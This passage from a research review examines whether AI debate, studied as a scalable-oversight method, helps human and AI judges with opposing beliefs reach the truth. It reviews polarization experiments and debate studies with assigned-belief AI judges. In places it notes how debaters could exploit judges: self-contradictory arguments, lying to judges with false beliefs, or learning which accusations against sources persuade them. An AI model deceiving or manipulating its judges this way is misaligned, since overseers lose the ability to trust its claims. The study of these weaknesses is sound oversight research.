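The gun-control experiment took place in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, and opinions hardly changed. The clearest effect was that evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws among people who had favoured them. In the minimum-wage experiment, people who had wanted a low minimum wage named a figure about 60 cents higher after watching two videos in favour of raising it than after watching one on each side. People who had wanted a high minimum wage lowered their figure by about $1.70 after watching two videos against raising it.

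In the death-penalty experiment, both supporters and opponents believed more strongly in deterrence, by about one point on a seven-point scale, when they read two studies that found it instead of two that found none. Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects of one-sided evidence on people with different starting opinions. Of these, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant.

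This does not yet answer the 1979 experiment, because two people can respond in the same direction to each study and still diverge after reading both, as Alice and Bob did in the earlier section on the death penalty. Guess and Coppock's data allow a more direct test, which compares people who read one study on each side with people who read two inconclusive studies. If mixed evidence drives people apart, it should raise belief in deterrence among supporters and lower it among opponents. Instead, the mixed evidence produced parallel updating, raising belief by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, although the supporters' increase could be due to chance.

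One experiment found that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction saying it had not. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired in this way.

These averages could still hide some people who moved the wrong way. Nobody can observe how the same person would have answered without the evidence, so Guess and Coppock conclude only that backlash is rare. In their minimum-wage experiment, people's preferred wages were more spread out after videos by two older presenters, one on each side, than after irrelevant videos (a standard deviation of $4.28 against $2.77). Either some people moved away from the evidence, or some moved further than others.

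This is fairly good news for debate. On average, a judge who dislikes a piece of evidence will still shift their view in the direction it supports, but may not shift far enough to change the verdict.

### Prior belief against the quality of an argument

In a debate, the better argument should win. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann measured how much people's ratings of an argument depend on its quality and how much they depend on whether people already agree with it. They published the three experiments in *Cognition*, and Hedrih (2025) describes them in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

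Participants said how true they thought eight political claims were, such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S.", and rated the quality of an argument about each one. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but agreeing with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much. Whether they were asked for their beliefs before or after the ratings made no apparent difference.

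The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment with 152 people, who rated self-contradictory arguments above appeals to authority. An AI debater could exploit this by making a case that sounds substantial but contradicts itself, unless its opponent points out the contradiction.

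Whether belief matters three times as much as argument quality depends on how far apart the compared beliefs are. In a smaller experiment by the same group, with 112 people, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*) found that good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones on a six-point scale. Each step of agreement with the claim on a seven-point scale added 0.20 points. Belief has the larger effect (1.2 points) when comparing people who think the claim "extremely false" with people who think it "extremely true". Between people one step apart, quality matters more than three times as much as belief. The comparison also depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments.

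Preferring arguments for conclusions one already agrees with isn't necessarily irrational, as these researchers also point out. If someone has good reason to believe a claim, an argument for it is more likely to have true premises. But this defence works less well for the rearranged arguments, because the premises were the same. A reader might still think that those premises, taken together, favour one side. None of these experiments measured whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, so they show how judges might rate a debate but not whether the judges would diverge after it.

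### Experiments that supply the background beliefs

The experiments described so far used topics on which people already had opinions, and the researchers did not know what else their participants believed. Jern and colleagues avoided this by inventing a topic and telling participants everything relevant to it.

In one experiment, 417 participants diagnosed a patient who had one of four fictional diseases. Two of these, L1 and L2, were "allozedic", and the other two, Y1 and Y2, were "hypozedic". Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, then said whether they thought the patient's disease was allozedic or hypozedic and how sure they were. They then saw two contradictory test results and answered again.

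One of Jern and colleagues' illustrations shows numerically why two doctors should diverge here, using the same arithmetic as their example about the strength of deterrence. One test indicates L1 and the other indicates Y1. This pair of results is seven times as likely if the patient has L1 or Y1 as if the patient has L2 or Y2.

| Disease | Dr. A before | Dr. A after | Dr. B before | Dr. B after |
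|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| L2 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Y2 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Y1 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Dr. A's probability for a hypozedic disease rises from 0.65 to 0.82, and Dr. B's falls from 0.35 to 0.18. Dr. A thinks L1 is rare, so the test that named it was probably wrong, which leaves the test that named Y1. Dr. B reasons the other way round. Each doctor discounts a test because of a prior belief and becomes more confident in that belief. Jern and colleagues use this to argue that biased assimilation is not always a mistake, because here it follows from applying Bayes' rule once. They add that a doctor who ignored the unwelcome test, instead of allowing some chance that it was right, would become overconfident.

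If the tests had said L2 and Y2 instead, both doctors should have moved to 0.5. Jern and colleagues therefore compared three conditions. The test results should have made people more certain in the polarization condition and less certain in the moderation condition. In the control condition, the tests named only the class of disease, one for each class, so people should not have changed their minds. The researchers also told some participants that the tests could not both be accurate and asked them which one was more likely to be right.

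| Condition | Response the theory predicts | Gave it when asked which test was accurate | Gave it when not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | More certain | 43% | Fewer than 40% |
| Moderation | Less certain | 63% | 52% |
| Control | Equally certain | 39% | 42% |

In the control condition, only 22% of people asked about accuracy and 20% of those not asked became more certain. So people's certainty increased more often when they had good reason for it. But among those not asked about accuracy, the most common response in the polarization condition was to become less certain (40%), which is wrong by Bayes' rule. Asking the question seemed to help, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance. Jern and colleagues describe their results as qualified support for the theory.

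Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people, all of whom had to say which test was more likely to be accurate. In the polarization condition, 44.8% became more certain, compared with 30.5% in the control condition. But the average change in belief was almost the same in both conditions, because the increases in certainty were too small to outweigh the decreases among everyone else. In the moderation condition, people became much less certain than in the control condition.

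A second experiment, with 1,206 people, showed the same pattern. People readily became less certain when the theory implied they should, but followed it only weakly when it implied they should become more certain.

### Keeping only a few possibilities in mind

Gelpí and colleagues explain this with a model of someone who cannot consider every possibility at once. The person starts with a small number of guesses, chosen at random according to how common each disease is. When the test results arrive, the person gives more weight to the guesses that predicted them. If one guess comes to dominate, the person drops the weak ones and may then consider some alternatives. The model behaves almost like an ideal Bayesian with 100 guesses but often goes wrong with two.

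Dr. A's probability that the disease is hypozedic should rise from 0.65 to 0.82. If Dr. A can hold only two guesses, both will be hypozedic 42% of the time, and Dr. A will then be certain that the disease is hypozedic whatever the tests show. Both will be allozedic 12% of the time, and the tests again change nothing. The tests affect the verdict only in the remaining 46% of cases, when Dr. A has one guess of each kind. Averaged over many such doctors, and leaving out the search for alternatives, the probability rises only to 0.73. In the moderation condition, it falls to 0.57 instead of 0.50.

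The two-guess model fitted people's answers best in both experiments. In the first, the data favoured it over the ideal Bayesian by a factor of about nine, which is moderate evidence. But the model predicts that people will change too little in both directions, whereas they changed a good deal when the theory implied they should become less certain. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that people may lose confidence more easily than they gain it when the evidence is ambiguous.

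In this task, people with limited attention should diverge less than ideal reasoners would, although researchers often blame limited attention or memory for polarization. A judge with more time or a better memory could therefore diverge more, if the judge's background beliefs justified it. But in the double-counting example, better reasoning would remove the divergence. Whether careful reasoning brings judges together depends on why they disagreed.

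### Evidence on motivated reasoning

The usual alternative to these explanations is motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want. Taber and Lodge argue that people immediately like or dislike a political topic, and that this feeling then guides what they look for and which arguments they attack. They also accept that it may be reasonable for people who have thought carefully about a question to trust their existing opinion over a new argument from a political opponent. So when people search at length for flaws in a surprising argument, this is weak evidence that they want to protect their opinion.

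In their second experiment, Gelpí and colleagues gave some people a reason to prefer one answer. Participants read about a problem in their home state, such as acid in a lake, which had either a human or a natural cause. For half of them, one cause would mean a 5% increase in their taxes. These people said the issue affected them more, but the tax did not detectably change how they responded to the test results. Adding motivated reasoning to the model made it fit the data worse. Among people facing the tax, those who thought the issue affected them most moved slightly towards the answer that would raise their taxes, though the researchers treat this as preliminary.

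A hypothetical tax is a much weaker motive than a lifelong political loyalty, so this result does not rule out motivated reasoning about the death penalty. The experiment also showed how hard it is to exclude people's existing beliefs. The researchers gave everyone a chart of how common each cause was, but liberals and moderates still started out more inclined to blame human activity for the acid. Conservatives did not lean either way.

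*Reasoning about climate change* (2023) compared people's immediate judgements of climate arguments with their judgements after thinking. If people engage in motivated reasoning, using deliberation to defend their side, thinking should produce a distinctive pattern of bias. The study found no results that only motivated reasoning could explain. Some results fitted a simpler account in which people judge arguments by how well the arguments match their existing beliefs.

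### What would distinguish rational divergence from bias

Divergence alone fits both explanations, so an observer also needs to know what people believed about the sources and methods before they saw the evidence. In the 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues selected students partly for thinking that the relevant research supported their view, so supporters and opponents apparently each believed the research was on their side. But Jern and colleagues' first explanation of the experiment assumes that both groups thought the experts disagreed with them.

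Under the opposite assumption, Alice and Bob should move closer together. If Alice gives a probability of 0.8 both to deterrence and to the experts agreeing with her, the two conflicting studies should lower her belief from 0.80 to 0.69. Bob has the opposite views, so his belief should rise from 0.20 to 0.31. The clue makes the first explanation harder to believe, although thinking that research supports one's view is not quite the same as thinking that most experts do. Jern and colleagues' other explanation, about the strength of the deterrent effect, doesn't depend on this assumption.

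The diagnosis experiments avoid such guesswork because the researchers supplied the background beliefs. They show that these beliefs can change how people respond to the same evidence, roughly in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts. They don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory, or that the students in the 1979 study were reasoning this way. They also leave out trust, since everyone knew how accurate the tests were, whereas the judges in the water study disagreed about whether the agency was honest.

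An older experiment that Jern and colleagues discuss did vary trust. Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked people to judge an invented lawsuit in which a company was suing an investor over a hostile message on an online bulletin board. The two sides disagreed about six issues, including whether the message had caused the company's collapse and whether the law should treat the bulletin board like a newspaper or like a telephone. Some participants first read that the investor was honest, and others that he was dishonest. Those who thought he was honest tended to rule for him and take his side on all six issues, while the others tended to do the opposite.

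Holyoak and Simon thought this went further than logic justified, since the investor's shady past is little evidence of whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper. Jern and colleagues reply that a dishonest person's claims are generally less likely to be true, so distrust can reasonably affect all six issues. That seems right for claims about what the investor did or intended, but it is much less convincing for the legal comparison, which a judge can assess without trusting him.

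A better test would ask people, before they see any evidence, how likely a particular result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The ratio of the two answers is that person's likelihood ratio. If people then updated their beliefs as their own ratios required, their divergence would be rational given their beliefs. If they changed their view of a study's reliability only after learning its result, the researcher could check whether the change was no larger than Bayes' rule allows or whether they had counted their prior twice.

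## Debate experiments with human judges who hold opposing beliefs

People in the psychology experiments read fixed texts. In a debate, an opponent answers each argument, which might help judges with opposing beliefs more than a pair of conflicting studies would. The earliest debate experiments could not test this because they asked about stories that judges had not read and had no reason to care about. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the questions. Longer debates between people helped the judges recruited by Michael and colleagues. When AI systems argued instead, those judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, partly because the AI debaters quoted the story less than half as much as people did. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More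 Truthful Answers*, later reported human accuracy of up to 88%.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 for their debates, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and picked 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the rest were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

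The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had labelled true or false by checking them against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. For each claim, a judge answered true or false, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of argument and answered again. The debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false answer, and the judges could not open any of these pages. Each protocol produced 448 sessions of about 11 minutes each.

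| Judges and protocol | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, and the sceptics stayed about two points behind. The two groups would not both have improved if debates had pushed each further towards its general view of COVID-19, because each would have gained accuracy on claims where the truth favoured its side and lost accuracy on the rest. If the truth favoured each side about equally often, the gains and losses would have cancelled out. If it mostly favoured the mainstream side, the sceptics would have become less accurate.

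The gain across all debates is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but the evidence for each group alone is weaker. Sceptics corrected 38 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. If debate made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Mainstream judges corrected 36 and abandoned 20, for which the corresponding figure is about 5%. Both calculations treat sessions as independent, but each judge took part in about nine debates, so the evidence is probably weaker than these figures suggest.

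Final accuracy among mainstream judges was 15.2 points higher after debates than after consultancies, a clear difference. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). A caption in the paper gives p < 0.01 instead, but 0.2 fits the number of sessions. Rahman and colleagues also suggest that debate evens out the two groups' performance while consultancy favours sceptics, but their test of this was not significant either (p = 0.13).

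The researchers also did not assign judges to protocols at random, which further weakens the comparison between consultancy and debate. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from having better or more practised judges. The comparison of answers before and after each debate does not have this problem, since it involves the same judges.

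### How debate protected right answers

Debate corrected mainstream judges' wrong answers no more often than consultancy did, but these judges abandoned far fewer right answers in debate. When a consultant argued against their correct initial answer, they abandoned it in about half of the sessions, whereas a debate always includes someone defending the right answer.

The same pattern appears at every level of initial confidence:

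| Initial confidence | Right answers lost in debate | Right answers lost in consultancy | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Wrong answers corrected in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 11.8% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 20.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100) | 13.1% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

At all three confidence levels, judges abandoned significantly fewer right answers in debate than in consultancy. The differences in how many wrong answers they corrected were not significant at any level, and the most confident judges corrected more in consultancy than in debate.

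Debate corrected most of the wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence but only a third of those they had held with strong confidence, which means that a confidently wrong judge will usually stay wrong after a debate. This gives no reason to suspect divergence, because parallel updating would produce the same pattern, since a strong prior takes strong evidence to overturn.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate, though from a poor start. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debates improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancies worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Only after debates, then, did the judges do better than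 someone who always says 50%. (Some of them may not have meant their ratings as probabilities. On a true-or-false question, a confidence below 50 would mean that they expected to be wrong.)

### False beliefs about new technology

In Rahman's study, the judges' general views did little to predict how they would judge particular claims. The two groups started with almost the same accuracy. For example, someone who trusts masks may be no better than a sceptic at guessing how cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

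Carro and colleagues linked general beliefs to particular questions more closely. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is unlikely to believe that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and will find it more plausible that the government funded research into such flights and then gave up. They call judges with the true general belief "grounded" and those with the false one "erroneous". Before the sessions, about two-thirds of participants' answers to the particular questions matched their general beliefs.

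Each participant judged only one session. Judges read a finished transcript of a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Judges in the consultancy condition could question the consultant.

| Protocol | Judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Grounded | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
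| Consultancy | Grounded | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Erroneous | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

This is a cleaner test of divergence because the true statement always fitted the grounded judges' general belief, so debates that drove the groups apart would have made the erroneous judges less accurate. Their accuracy more than doubled, and the gap between the groups shrank from 42 points to 26. The erroneous judges improved more, mainly because more of them started out wrong. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in each group (13 of 36 among erroneous judges and 6 of 18 among grounded ones).

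The judges in the debate condition started below 50% accuracy, so even random changes to their answers would have made them more accurate. Of the 92 judges, 23 changed their answers. Because 54 of the 92 had started out wrong, random changes would have produced about 13 or 14 corrections. There were 19, so debate seems to have done more than make judges change their answers at random.

The samples are small, though. The overall gain was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the gain within each group was not. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The answer key is another weak point, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no expert in the relevant fields checked them. A well-informed judge might dispute one statement they labeled true, that 3D printing has already made it possible to fabricate human organs.

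Even after the debate, most erroneous judges chose the wrong answer. With the earlier reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an honest debater's expected reward would be 0.40 with judges like the grounded ones and −0.11 with judges like the erroneous ones. The second figure comes from only 45 people, so the true value could be positive. But it illustrates that debate can make a group of judges more accurate and still reward debaters for lying to them.

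### Transfer and confidence

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the effect of a debate carries over to related questions. They showed 89 other judges a debate on one question and then asked them a different question about the same development. For instance, after the debate on the supersonic flight ban, a judge might answer whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find that question easier.

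Accuracy rose from 50.6% on the question before the debate to 58.4% on the new question afterwards, but 58.4% is not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues take its closeness to the 57.6% among judges who answered the debated question as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the margin of error is wide, and accuracy on the new question could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 15 points higher than on the debated one. Grounded judges' accuracy fell slightly, from 73.2% to 70.7%, so the whole gain came from erroneous judges.

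Carro and colleagues tested whether a developer could get more accurate verdicts by keeping only the confident ones. They used a larger pool of judges, which included people who had read a debate and would later discuss it with others. After the debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were correct, but these made up only 27.6% of the total.

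Filtering judges by confidence would probably not remove those with false background beliefs. Among the 92 judges in the main debate condition, those with false beliefs finished with an average confidence of 70, compared with 66 for the grounded judges, who were right far more often. Confidence was even less informative in consultancies, where it rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly.

### Pairs that averages can hide

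Both studies count against widespread divergence between the groups they compared. They say less about individual judges. Rahman and colleagues report that judges' confidence moved towards the truth in 60.2% of the sceptics' debates and 58.6% of the mainstream judges' debates. Now take one judge from each group and suppose that their responses are unrelated. The chance that exactly one of them moves towards the truth is

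$$0.602\times0.414+0.398\times0.586\approx0.48$$

So, given these results, the two judges could respond differently in almost half of all pairs. This figure only shows how much judges' responses can vary while both averages rise. It doesn't estimate divergence, because it includes judges who did not move and pairs who moved closer together. Two judges of the same claim would probably also respond more alike than the calculation assumes.

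To measure divergence directly, researchers would need to give the same transcript to judges with different beliefs and compare how their beliefs changed. Rahman's judges asked the debaters questions, so even two judges of the same claim read different debates. Carro's judges read fixed transcripts, and the data are public, so researchers could attempt this comparison for judges who happened to read the same transcript.

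Carro and colleagues also chose unfamiliar topics on which people would have only weak opinions, and the judges' average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100. Rahman's judges had stronger general views, but those views had little bearing on their accuracy. So neither experiment tested people whose strong beliefs favored opposite answers to the question being debated, as the 1979 experiment did with supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

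### Judges who defer to an AI

Judges may also form an opinion from the AI system's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who could consult an AI system and knew it was usually but not always right. Each question had two possible answers and covered law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI system would be right 75% of the time.

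In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to a chatbot. Half first read a short argument for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the 69% for those who didn't. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. The arguments did make people defer less to the chatbot. The odds people gave its answer rose about threefold if they had read the arguments and about fivefold if they had not.

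People who had read both arguments were also right more often when the chatbot was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. But their final probabilities were less accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 (lower is better). Deferring to the chatbot improves accuracy when it is right three times out of four.

A second experiment gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer to each question, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, but the list did not help. Both groups finished with almost the same accuracy as GPT-4, at 73% and 74%. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One explained that they had found nothing that "specifically disputed" the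 answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But finding no contradiction can be evidence that the AI is right. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction 40% of the time when the AI is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. Someone who finds none should multiply their odds that the AI is right by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while someone who finds one should divide those odds by 8.

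Across all the AI's wrong answers, the large drops should outweigh the small rises on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, so people should on average have become less confident. They became more confident instead, probably because they overestimated how reliably their research would expose an error. This would be a false auxiliary belief about their own abilities. Unlike distrust of a health agency, which divides judges, it pushes them towards the same wrong answer.

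In a shorter version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined transcripts from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), who had found that people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who got the right answer had sent the chatbot fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who got the wrong one (5.6), and people did best when they sent none. This suggests that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the chatbot. That strategy can do better than either the person or the chatbot alone, but it provides no check on the chatbot's answers to questions that people cannot answer themselves, which are the questions scalable oversight is meant for.

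Judges in a debate between two copies of the same AI system cannot simply defer to the system, because the copies disagree. They may still guess which side it would take if asked directly. Recchia and colleagues give the example of judges deciding whether a powerful system is truthful when it claims to be aligned with human values. The system's good record on other questions may incline them to believe it before the debate begins.

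### Trust and trained debaters

In the water study, the two judges diverged because they disagreed about the agency's honesty. None of these experiments measured judges' trust in the sources and then had debaters argue about it. In many experiments on stories, debaters could show judges verified quotations, which left little room for distrust. Rahman's judges could not check the cited web pages, so they had to decide what to believe. But the researchers grouped them by their views on COVID-19, not by whom they trusted.

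This matters because both groups' averages can rise while judges within each group diverge. Suppose the water is safe. In each group, half the judges are 90% sure the agency is honest, and the other half are 10% sure. All of them start with a probability of 0.5 that the water is safe. With the numbers used earlier, a reassuring study moves the trusting judges to 0.85 and the suspicious ones to 0.28. The average probability of the true answer rises from 0.50 to 0.57 in both groups, although half the judges in each have moved away from the truth.

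In some of Rahman's consultancies, the consultant argued for a wrong answer that the judge already held. Sceptical judges switched to the right answer in 13 of 47 such sessions, and mainstream judges in 4 of 43. These switches might reflect distrust, with judges moving away from whatever the consultant argued for. But judges might also have switched because they found the case for their own view surprisingly weak, or because their first answer was a guess.

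The debaters seem to have relied mostly on evidence. Two AI models classified the arguments, and both identified conflicting evidence as the most common strategy, appearing for 67% of claims with both groups of judges. They rarely identified appeals to emotion or attempts to build rapport.

Training debaters to win over particular judges might change this. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 had no such training and argued as prompted, without knowing the judge's beliefs. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stick to a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards agreeing with each other. A debater rewarded for persuading particular judges could learn which accusations against a source work on them. Khan and colleagues found that optimising debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate, but in those debates one side could expose the other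 by quoting a text hidden from the judge.

Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters statements to argue for, and they acknowledge that their results therefore describe average performance. The results do not cover the worst case, in which a debater can search for the claim its judge is most likely to get wrong.

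## Debate experiments with AI judges given opposing beliefs

An AI judge can read the same debate twice, with a different belief each time and no memory of the first reading. This lets researchers compare its two verdicts, which the human experiments did not allow. But researchers have to give the judge each belief, and a model told to hold a view may not hold it the way a person does.

### How researchers give a judge a belief

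Carro and colleagues had to supply beliefs because the models already answered most questions correctly. Before any debate, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement about 85% of the time, which left few errors to correct.

They mainly used a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In it they stated a general belief, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and told the judge to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions."

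They also tried giving the model a persona, a description of a person for it to play. They followed the method of *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) and drew one attribute at random from each of five categories: disability, religion, race, gender and politics.

Another method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Carro and colleagues recorded these while a model answered questions in character, for example as a sceptic with a lifelong fear of flying, and again while it answered as an ordinary assistant. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v. While the model judged a debate, they adjusted its activations h at eight consecutive layers:

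$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

The term ⟨h,v⟩ measures how far the activations point in the persona's direction. If it is below the threshold τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ, and otherwise nothing changes. This keeps the model partly in character without instructing it to play a part.

When three small open models were the judges, their answers before the debate matched the intended belief 58% of the time with the activation method alone, 76% with the system prompt alone, and 79% with all three methods combined. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time. The larger commercial models, which received only system prompts in the single-judge experiments, followed their assigned beliefs more closely than people followed their own.

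### Same transcripts, opposite beliefs

The table shows how often five commercial models picked the true statement before and after a debate. Each cell covers 190 to 198 pairs of answers.

| Judge | Grounded | Erroneous | No assigned belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 86.4% → 84.8% |
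| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 92.9% → 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 91.8% → 91.3% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the two groups moved apart after reading the same transcripts. Each change is small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.50 and 0.13), but the pattern recurred when judges read a debate and then answered a different question about the same development. Grounded judges rose from 88.9% to 96.5%, and erroneous judges fell from 14.6% to 5.6%. The groups also moved apart in all seven sets of panel experiments, in which each judge gave a verdict alone after the debate. Those experiments reused the same transcripts, so they are not fully independent evidence.

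The effect is clearest in GPT-5.2. Its grounded judges corrected 26 of their 27 wrong answers and abandoned none of their right ones. Its erroneous judges abandoned 28 of their 33 right answers and corrected only 6 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 became more accurate after the debates when it had no assigned belief, so the false belief reversed the effect of the debates on this model.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro's erroneous judges corrected 40 of their 191 wrong answers but abandoned all 7 of their right ones, so four-fifths of their answers ended up wrong. A debater who gains 1 for a win and loses 1 for a defeat would have an expected score of −0.60 for arguing the truth to such judges.

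Judges' verdicts can move apart even when their probabilities don't. Claude's average confidence fell from 87 to 82 among grounded judges and from 83 to 80 among erroneous ones. If we read these ratings as probabilities and assume that judges were equally confident in right and wrong answers, the average probability of the true statement fell from 0.80 to 0.78 among grounded judges and from 0.26 to 0.25 among erroneous ones, so the groups did not diverge. The same rough calculation for GPT-5.2 does show divergence, with a rise from 0.77 to 0.80 among grounded judges and a fall from 0.32 to 0.28 among erroneous ones.

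Without an assigned belief, all three small open models became less accurate after debates, and Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the decline came from the order of the arguments. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. The order carries no information about the truth, so a rational judge would ignore it.

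### Belief or instruction?

A rational judge could behave as GPT-5.2 did if the assigned belief changed how the judge interpreted the debaters' statements. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A judge who was sure that no such aircraft existed might conclude that this debater invents facts, and so trust the opponent more. The debater's honesty would then play the same role as the health agency's honesty in the water study.

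A simpler explanation is that the judges were following instructions. After the debate, the prompt told them to take their previously stated belief into account, to use only that belief and the arguments, and not to rely on general knowledge. They could change their minds if the debate gave "sufficiently strong reasons". The question before the debate included none of these instructions. An erroneous judge who got that first question right had probably drawn on general knowledge, which the later prompt ruled out. Accuracy could therefore have fallen even with a blank transcript. Carro and colleagues could have checked this by giving some judges the final prompt without a debate, but they don't report doing so.

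Instructions can't be the whole explanation, because consultancy used nearly the same final prompt and had the opposite effect. Claude's grounded judges fell from 92% to 75% after consultancies, and its erroneous judges rose from 11% to 21%. One possible reason is that the two debaters had to argue from opposing general beliefs, so one of them always shared the judge's assigned belief, and a judge playing a part could side with that debater. In half of the consultancies, by contrast, the only speaker argued from the belief opposite to the judge's.

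In the panel experiments, judges were about 10 points more confident after a debate when their answer matched the assigned belief, and only 3.5 points more confident when it was right. This doesn't show whether the judges held the belief or were acting, because both would produce the same pattern. The activation method should be a better test because it doesn't instruct the judge to keep a belief. Used alone, it produced no divergence in any of the three small models, but this is weak evidence because those models did not diverge with a system prompt either.

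*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals, which aim at a particular conclusion. Experimenters can encourage accuracy by telling people that they will have to justify their opinions, and directional reasoning by reminding them of their party loyalties. Carro's judges were given something like both goals, since they had to stay in character but could revise their view for good reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory, and that some of the mixed results may reflect how each model handled the conflict. This could explain why, with the same wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a fifth of its wrong answers and GPT-5.2 corrected almost none.

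The instruction explanation fits the data at least as well as rational divergence does. The results are better evidence of what happens when a judge has a fixed false belief than of how often AI judges rationally diverge. Researchers could run the test suggested earlier for people by asking fresh copies of a judge for their likelihood ratios before the debate and comparing these with how the judge's opinion later changes.

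### Judges modelled on real people

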